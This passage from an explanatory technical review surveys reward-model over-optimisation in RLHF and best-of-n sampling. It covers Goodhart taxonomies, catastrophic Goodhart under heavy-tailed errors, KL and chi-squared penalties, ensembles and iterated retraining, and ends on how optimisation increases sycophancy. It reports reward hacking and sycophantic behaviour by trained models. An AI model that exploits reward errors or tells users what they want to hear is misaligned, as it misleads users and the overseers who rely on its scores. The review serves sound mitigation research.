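| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored the pothole above the usual answer, the sponge. The gold model is a reward model with its own errors, and the experiment can't detect any that it shares with the proxies. The experiment also doesn't cover cases where people's labels fail to match what they want.

### Newer training runs

The same rise and fall appears when an AI judge supplies the reward by checking replies against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and graded the policy every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The stronger judge's score then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions,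 the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. If the training judge had only scored every reply too high by the same amount, that would not explain why the stronger judge's scores fell. The stronger judge's errors might have changed as the policy changed, but the replies also became more uniform and template-like, which supports the simpler explanation that they got worse.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a milder effect with a KL penalty. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small proxy reward models for 600 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.005, and measured quality by the average score of two larger reward models, the gold reward. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. But the gold reward levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

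The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty, which fits Gao and colleagues' comparison with early stopping. In single runs with other coefficients, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations with a weak penalty (0.001) and by no more than 0.007 with stronger ones (0.01 and 0.05). One run per setting is limited evidence, and a longer run might have shown a larger fall. Still, half of a policy's apparent progress can be illusory without the policy getting worse.

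### Why random error alone doesn't lower quality

An error in the scores doesn't always cause over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that scores every reply too high by the same amount. This proxy ranks replies exactly as the gold reward does, so using it for best-of-n can't do harm.

Random error does cost something. Suppose the proxy score is $\hat X=X+Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is noise that has nothing to do with the reply's quality. Replies with very high scores then tend to be both good and lucky, so they are less good than they look. Researchers call this regressional Goodhart. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward of a reply with score $\hat x$ is

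$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a reply that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. With nine times as much variance in the noise it is 0.4 points better. The fraction is always positive, however, so a higher score always goes with a higher expected gold reward. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less effective but can't make quality fall. (The formula also holds approximately when the noise isn't normal but stays within narrow limits.)

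Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall, so their proxies must have had a different kind of error. They think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the policy towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers are already too long.

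The taxonomy has two other categories. In causal Goodhart, the reward model rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that their formulas may fail for more capable models.

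### Errors that vary with quality

Quality can also fall without any unfamiliar text, if the reward model's scores vary more for bad replies than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With two draws, selection helps if ranking accuracy, the rate at which a correct answer outscores a wrong one, is above half. With many draws, only the extreme scores matter. If both kinds of score are normally distributed and the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, a wrong answer will almost always score highest given enough draws, even if correct answers score higher on average.

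The wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$n^\star=e^{\frac{1}{2}(g/s)^2}$$

where $g$ is how far the average score of correct answers lies above that of wrong ones, and $s$ is how much larger the standard deviation is for wrong answers' scores. Suppose correct answers average 1 point and wrong ones 0, and correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the figure for wrong answers is 1.5, they catch up after about 7 draws. If it is 1.25, they need about 3,000. Small differences in spread, which ranking accuracy hardly reflects, can therefore decide whether 16 draws are safe. (The formula gives a rough scale, and accuracy may peak at a different $n$.)

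Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens to average quality as $n$ grows under several kinds of error. They assume that quality has an upper limit:

| Error in the scores | Average quality as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, equally spread for all replies | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (more extreme values than normal) | Rises to a plateau |
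| Heavy-tailed (extreme values much more common) | Returns to the average of a single draw, after any earlier gain |
| Normal, most spread out on bad replies | Can end below a single draw |

In one simulation of the last kind, quality fell even though the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

The number of draws also determines which reward-model errors can affect the selected replies. At $n=64$, 47% of selected replies come from the top-scoring 1%, calculated as in the earlier example. An error confined to the top 0.1% has little effect until $n$ approaches 1,000, so you can't reliably predict the results at 1,000 draws from a test that shows steady improvement up to 32.

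Real reward models did fairly well in tests by Gui and colleagues. The first test covered five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 replies per prompt. Clear failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all involved writing code. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, no reward model showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy when it was given the question. When one of the models scored the answers without the question, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. None of these tasks involved harmful text, where a reward model's errors may be different.

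### When a KL penalty can't help

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when the penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a reply and $X$ is the reward model's error.

Their negative result depends on two premises. The first is that errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. It does so by very occasionally writing an extremely high-scoring reply and otherwise behaving like the reference model.

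Suppose the chance that a reply from the reference model scores above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy could raise its average score by about 10 points or more if 1% of its replies scored above 1,000. Only one in a billion of the reference model's replies scores that high, so the KL divergence would be about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead wrote one reply in 100,000 that scored above a million, its average would rise by at least as much, and the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$, which isn't heavy-tailed, the divergence would be about 10 nats for either strategy.

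The second premise is that true quality is light-tailed, so extremely good replies are very rare. A policy very close to the reference model therefore can't be much better on average. If both premises hold, a policy can have enormous proxy reward, almost no KL penalty and no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. It can happen without quality falling below its starting level.

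The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one, because it would seldom or never sample the extreme replies.

The positive result needs stronger premises. Error and quality must both be light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality must have no upper limit. Then, as the KL coefficient shrinks towards zero, the average quality of the best policy rises without limit. This resembles regressional Goodhart, where some of the optimisation goes into noise but the text keeps improving.

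To find out which result applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were mostly close enough to a normal distribution to count as light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

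They also used an automated search to find strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama 7B-chat was so unlikely to write it that making the model do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. That change would raise the average score by about 0.02 points. This is far from catastrophic Goodhart, though a stronger search might find strings with more extreme scores.

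Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed, but they don't show that the errors are independent of quality. That assumption of independence probably fails in practice. In one of the paper's examples without independence, true quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on replies within one standard deviation of the mean. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all of the highest-scoring replies are of ordinary quality with large errors, so selecting strongly for high scores doesn't improve true quality.

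Kwa and colleagues think that dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, even though open reward models seem to be light-tailed. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails. Either way, a KL penalty protects quality only if the reward model's errors are distributed in a suitable way.

### How much optimisation the preference data support

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, so the policy should be able to move further before quality stops improving. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much further. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move by at most $K$ nats, they prove that the gain in average gold reward is at most

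$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. So the gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

This is because the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A budget of $K$ nats allows about as much improvement as choosing the best of $e^K$ replies. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, so they can't support more improvement than choosing the best of those. The paper also constructs a set of comparisons and a policy that come close to the limit.

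In this model, with $p=1$, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 13 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats. A budget much above this is wasted, but the theorem doesn't show that it does harm. The theorem gives an upper limit on the gain, so it describes a plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a fall.

The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different replies are independent draws from a normal distribution, so comparing two replies gives no information about a third, however similar it is. Real reward models work only because they generalise between similar replies. The share $p$ is a very crude stand-in for that generalisation.

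The experiments used more realistic scores. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With each proxy, they then selected among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of replies.

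For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The $\log M$ curve fitted slightly better than the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve when the researchers made the labels noisy, but statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The data are therefore clear evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root.

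The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curves may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They used a reward model in place of people and reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy. The 13-nat figure also doesn't apply directly to PPO, which uses more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

### A small average error can hide a large one

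Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error or accuracy on text like its training data. Optimisation can then move the policy to text that was rare in those data, where a good average is little evidence that the reward model is accurate. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a low average error but the policy that is optimal for it has high regret. Regret measures how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

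The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The reward model was trained on many ordinary harmful answers and scores them low. But harmful answers can take countless forms, such as text with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some will be almost absent from the training data. The reward model can score these very high with little effect on its average error.

Suppose one kind of reply makes up one in 100,000 of the reference model's replies, and the reward model scores it 12 points too high, which puts it 10 points above everything else. This mistake adds only 0.00012 points to the average error. But with a KL coefficient of 0.5, the policy that maximises the training objective would write this kind of reply 99.98% of the time.

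The paper proves that a KL penalty doesn't rule this out. If every prompt has some bad reply that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to write, a reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly on average and still lead to a policy with high regret. If the training data cover every possible reply, a small enough average error does guarantee a good policy. But the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest reply, and for a language model it is too small to achieve in practice.

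These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the test, but not how often ordinary training produces one. They also assume that policy training reaches its optimum. In a run of 320,000 samples, the reply with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about three times, so training could begin to reinforce it. A reply with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear. Because rare replies are seldom sampled, low-scored ones can survive training, and training also fails to find many of the reward model's mistakes.

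### Errors that harm training and errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which scoring errors change the course of policy-gradient training. It finds that an error on a sufficiently improbable reply has almost no effect, even if training could calculate its updates exactly instead of estimating them from samples. This guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. Errors on replies that already score below the policy's average are also usually harmless, because training makes those replies rarer anyway.

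The most obvious harmful error is scoring a bad reply above the best one, as in the 1% example. A subtler error is giving a middling score to a bad but common reply. The policy may then settle on that reply and take a very long time to find anything better.

Training can favour a mediocre reply over the best one because the push on each reply is its probability times its reward advantage over the average. Suppose the best reply has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push on the best reply is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, while the push on the mediocre one is 0.3 × 1.24, or about 0.37. The mediocre reply gains so much faster that it can take probability away from the best one. Once the policy produces the mediocre reply almost every time, updates become tiny and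 progress stalls.

A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre reply at −1 would avoid the trap, because only the best reply would then be above average. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best reply is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a single prompt and a simplified policy in which training on one reply doesn't directly affect similar ones. When the best and mediocre replies are similar, learning the mediocre one doesn't necessarily delay learning the best one.

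The researchers used these ideas to improve ranking accuracy as a test of reward models. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected reply still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the gain in gold reward, which again came from a separate reward model. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. To find out whether a reward model will lead to over-optimisation, a developer still has to train a policy against it and check the resulting text by other means.

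## Methods for limiting over-optimisation

A developer can limit over-optimisation by pushing less hard on the score or by making the score harder to exploit. Pushing less hard tends to leave more of the bad text that the reward model correctly ranks low. Two invented prompts show how large this cost can be:

| Kind of reply | Score | Ordinary prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, scored correctly | 0 | 20% | 90% |
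| Good | 2 | 79% | 9% |
| Bad, scored too high | 3 | 1% | 1% |

The ordinary prompt, from the earlier example, gets the fewest bad replies with 3 draws, while the hard prompt needs 25. If both prompts get 3 draws, the hard one gets a bad reply 76% of the time. Using 25 draws for both raises the ordinary prompt's rate of bad replies from 3.8% to 22%.

### Tuning the strength of selection

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues look for the point where stronger selection stops improving true quality. They study two variants of best-of-n that a developer can adjust more finely.

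Soft best-of-n draws $n$ replies and picks one at random, favouring higher scores:

$$P(\text{pick } y_i)=\frac{e^{\lambda r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r(y_j)}}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the method is equally likely to return any of the replies it has drawn, and at very large $\lambda$ it becomes ordinary best-of-n. With many draws, its output distribution approaches the tilted optimum for a KL coefficient of $1/\lambda$. It can return a low-scored reply even when it has drawn better ones. If one of 16 replies scores 0 and the rest score 2, $\lambda=1$ returns the low one 0.9% of the time, while best-of-16 never does.

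Best-of-Poisson draws one reply, plus a random number of extra replies set by a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and returns the one with the highest score. If a share $u$ of the policy's replies score no higher than a given reply, the selected reply also scores no higher than it with probability $u\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$. Khalaf and colleagues show that the method's trade-off between average rank and KL divergence is within about 0.007 nats of the best possible. But with $\mu=2$, or three draws on average, the method draws only one reply 13.5% of the time, and the user gets that reply whatever its score. On the ordinary prompt it returns a low-scored reply 4% of the time, five times as often as best-of-3.

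According to the paper's main theorem, average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem requires stronger selection to shift probability towards higher-scored replies in a regular way, which best-of-n and best-of-Poisson both do. But it allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. For example, if replies are good when their proxy score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise, best-of-n returns a good reply 40% of the time with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 40 and 95% with 3,000. That gives two turning points. The claim holds for both methods if true reward, plotted against proxy rank, itself turns at most once. This condition seems plausible for averages over many prompts but less so for a single prompt, such as the riddle on which Gao and colleagues' gold score fell and then recovered.

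To find the turning point, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. The developer scores a set of replies with both the reward model and a gold standard, such as a larger reward model or an AI judge, and converts the proxy scores to ranks. For best-of-n, HedgeTune then solves

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the true reward of a reply at rank $u$. This is the condition for the average true reward to stop changing with $n$. On the ordinary prompt, counting good replies as 1 and bad ones as 0, the solution is 3.17, which rounds to 3.

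The gold-scored sample has to include some replies that the reward model misscored. A sample of 100 replies to the ordinary prompt has a 37% chance of containing none of the misscored 1%, and selection would then appear to keep helping indefinitely. Plotting the whole curve is also safer than relying on one solution of the equation, since the same data can show whether there are other turning points.

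In a controlled test, the researchers took 60,000 replies to one summarisation prompt and introduced proxy errors only in the top few per cent. With errors in the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws. They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger reward model, and scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Where over-optimisation appeared, tuning any of the three methods avoided the fall in true reward. Some proxies were so poor that the best setting was to make no selection.

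### The dispute over best-of-n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how close a selection method can get to a good comparison policy in expected true reward. The answer depends on the reward model's average squared error on the original policy's samples, $\varepsilon^2$, and on coverage. Coverage measures how much more probable the comparison policy's replies are under that policy than under the original policy.

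With coverage held fixed, the best achievable guarantee is a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$. Best-of-n can guarantee only a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even with the best choice of $n$. Ignoring constants, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the shortfall is 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for the best achievable guarantee. If $n$ is too large, the best-of-n shortfall can grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$. These are worst cases, in which the reward model misjudges replies that ordinary sampling rarely produces but best-of-n selects.

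Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which punishes large increases in a reply's probability much more. It aims for the distribution

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big\{0,\;\frac{r(y)-c}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where the cut-off $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reply's weight grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially, so a misscored reply gains less. Replies below the cut-off get a probability of exactly zero, which a KL penalty never gives.

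With $\beta=1$, the cut-off on the ordinary prompt is 0.76, so the method removes every low-scored reply. On the hard prompt, the cut-off is −0.79, below all the scores, and low-scored replies stay common. The method therefore removes all low-scored text only when the policy writes enough higher-scored text to replace it.

In practice the software estimates $c$ from a batch of samples. It then draws new replies and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it draws one more reply and returns it unchecked. On the ordinary prompt, with 16 attempts and an exact cut-off, that fallback would return a low-scored reply about once in 65,000 requests.

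Drawing more samples brings the method's output closer to its target distribution but doesn't make it favour high reward scores more strongly, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as $n$ grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall.

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable result, that tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but they measure performance by win rate. They also measure the reward model's error differently, by how often it ranks two replies in the wrong order.

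A method can have a high win rate but a low expected reward. Suppose ordinary replies have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a dangerous reply has a quality of −50. Method A always returns a reply of quality 0.90. Method B returns one of quality 0.95 in 99% of cases and a dangerous one in the other 1%.

| | Win rate against a single ordinary reply | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 0.90 |
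| Method B | 94% | 0.44 |

The two theorems are therefore compatible. When replies are either right or wrong, expected reward and win rate coincide, and both papers find that tuned best-of-n is optimal. For open-ended writing, where a quality score of 0.7 has no clear meaning, Sriraman and Block have a good case for win rate. For safety, expected reward seems the better measure, because win rate counts a dangerous reply the same as any other loss. Sriraman and Block also point out that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the chi-squared method, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

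In both papers, best-of-n gets worse when $n$ is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant that avoids this. It draws $N$ replies, keeps the highest-scoring $N/M$ and returns one of those at random. With $M=2$ and 16 draws, for example, it picks at random from the top eight. Selection multiplies a misscored reply's probability by about $M$ at most, however large $N$ is. The developer still has to choose $M$, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where $n$ can be tuned.

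The variant can leave a lot of low-scored text. On the hard prompt, the top eight of 16 replies almost always include some bad ones, and the variant returns a low-scored reply 80% of the time. Drawing more replies doesn't help with $M=2$. With $M=16$, enough draws would remove the low-scored replies, but the variant would return misscored ones 16% of the time.

### Chi-squared penalties in training

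Developers can also use a chi-squared penalty when they train the policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a definition of reward hacking. They assume that the proxy has a positive correlation $\rho$ with true reward on text from the reference model. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference model. They prove that

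$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the policy's gain over the reference model, each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference model, and $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the divergence is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.8 standard deviations, true reward must rise by at least 0.25. With a proxy gain below 0.6, the theorem gives no assurance of improvement.

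The chi-squared divergence increases much more than the KL divergence when training makes a rare reply common. Raising a reply's probability from 0.001% to 1% adds about 0.07 nats to the KL divergence but about 10 to the chi-squared divergence. Penalising the chi-squared divergence therefore discourages a policy from exploiting an error on a rare reply, but it equally discourages raising the probability of a rare good reply.

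In their RLHF experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the gold standard for true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This difference is smaller than the spread between the KL runs (0.27), although the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07). The researchers chose the coefficients using true reward, which a developer would have to estimate. Using either penalty made a much larger difference than the choice between them, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like stopping early.

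Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, rather than assuming that the proxy itself is the right thing to optimise. This leads to a similar chi-squared penalty, but subtracts the part of the divergence that raised the proxy score. In the example above, their method guarantees a gain of 0.28 instead of 0.25. Across five test environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The developer still has to guess the correlation, and a lower guess makes the policy more cautious.

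In theory, a chi-squared penalty can reduce the probability of low-scored replies to zero. But a trained language model can't give any reply a probability of exactly zero, and neither paper measured how much low-scored text remained.

### What each method leaves behind

This table applies the methods to the two prompts. The penalty rows assume perfect training.

| Method | Ordinary: low-scored | Ordinary: misscored | Hard: low-scored | Hard: misscored |
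|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 20% | 1.0% | 90% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 73% | 3.0% |
| Best-of-16 | negligible | 14.9% | 18.5% | 14.9% |
| Best-of-Poisson, average 3 draws | 4.0% | 3.0% | 74% | 3.0% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 (or soft best-of-n with λ = 1 and many draws) | 3.2% | 3.2% | 51% | 11.4% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 1 | 0% | 2.2% | 71% | 3.8% |
| Random pick from the top 8 of 16 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 80% | 2.0% |

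On the ordinary prompt, every gentler method returns fewer bad replies in total than best-of-16. On the hard prompt, best-of-16 returns a bad reply 33% of the time, and the others do so between 62% and 82% of the time. (The same β doesn't mean the same strength for the two penalties, so the table can't show which is better overall.)

A developer who tunes a method on average quality over mostly ordinary prompts will choose a setting that does badly on hard ones. The developer can instead tune separately for groups of prompts, which requires gold scores for each group. Another option is to combine a gentle setting with training on the low-score tail, so that fewer prompts are hard.

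### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a policy will find it harder to exploit them all at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

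$$R(y)=\bar r(y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(y),\dots,r_5(y)\big)$$

Suppose one of five reward models scores a bad reply at 15 and the other four score it at 0, while all five score a good reply at 2. The bad reply has a mean of 3, so it still ranks above the good reply when the scores are averaged. Its lowest score is 0, and its penalised score with $\lambda=0.5$ is −15, so it ranks below the good reply under either of those rules.

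The researchers used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, while the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to remove it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality.

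Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human preference data and varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce reward models. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 replies, they gave their highest scores to different replies more than half the time.

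Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. On summaries, best-of-n with the largest reward models beat the starting policy 90% of the time using an ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% using one with the same pretraining and 85.3% using a single reward model. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble generally did worse than the other rules for combining scores.

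An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data. Summaries from a model trained for quality doubled in length, while those from a model trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. The members of each ensemble gave high scores to the same features, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. The researchers suggest that differences between reward models' scores are useful for borderline text, but that the models can all err in the same direction on text far from their training data.

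An ensemble also needs its members' scores to be on a common scale, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't guarantee. If one member scores every reply 5 points lower than the others do, the lowest score is always that member's. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

Neither paper measured low-scored text separately, but an ensemble can reduce it indirectly by making strong selection safer. Suppose that only some members give too high a score to each of four fifths of the misscored replies, and that taking the lowest score corrects those replies without changing anything else. Best-of-16 then returns a misscored reply 3.2% of the time instead of 14.9%. On the hard prompt, the total share of bad replies falls from 33% to 25%. The benefit would be smaller if a single member's mistake also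 lowered the scores of good replies.

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one of the same size. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, including putting several scoring heads on one shared network and averaging the weights of separately trained models. Reward models that share more of their network may also make more of the same errors.

### Retraining the reward model on fresh samples

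Developers can also keep a reward model accurate by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as Meta did. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how best to use such data. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, a large reward model labelled the preferred one, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and then a new policy.

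Over-optimisation generally decreased with each round, though a little remained after the fourth. For most versions, the gains shrank after three rounds. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version each round was reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters and a model provided the labels, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different for a large chatbot with human annotators.

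Fresh samples from a policy are good at revealing the reward model's mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit. If 1% of samples are bad replies of a kind that the reward model overrates, about 20 would appear in a round of 2,000. If training raises their share to 15%, about 300 would appear in the next round, giving the new reward model far more examples from which to learn to score them low.

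The same samples will almost never contain low-scored replies that training has already made very rare. A proxy trained only on the latest comparisons might therefore stop scoring such text low, and later training could make it more likely again. This may partly explain why keeping the old comparisons worked so well. Retraining can lower the probability of harmful text that the old proxy overrated, but developers still need a method that searches for rare text the old proxy already scored low.

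## How over-optimisation changes sycophancy, refusals and other safety-relevant behaviour

Over-optimisation makes a policy produce more of the bad text that its reward model overrates. Depending on what annotators liked and what the developer asked them to judge, the policy may become more flattering, more evasive or more willing to help with crimes. For most of the behaviours in this section, the reward model gave the bad text a high score.

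### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

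The researchers looked for a cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, and a statistical model predicted the annotators' choices from those labels. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

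Strong optimisation can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a reply that agrees with the user wins 56% of comparisons against an equally good reply that doesn't. The fitted reward model then scores the agreeing reply only 0.24 higher. If the reference model agrees half the time, perfect training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 makes the policy agree 92% of the time.

Optimising against a preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to choose among up to 32 replies to each prompt, sampled from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. When there were more replies to choose from, the chosen reply was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 against the same preference model, Claude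 2 repeated users' mistakes about poems more often and gave biased feedback more often. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, which may explain the difference.

A short calculation shows how one reward model can push in both directions. Let $p$ be the share of a policy's replies that are sycophantic, and let $\bar r_s$ and $\bar r_o$ be the average scores of its sycophantic and other replies. For the tilted optimum, lowering β changes $p$ at the rate

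$$\frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)}=p(1-p)\,(\bar r_s-\bar r_o)$$

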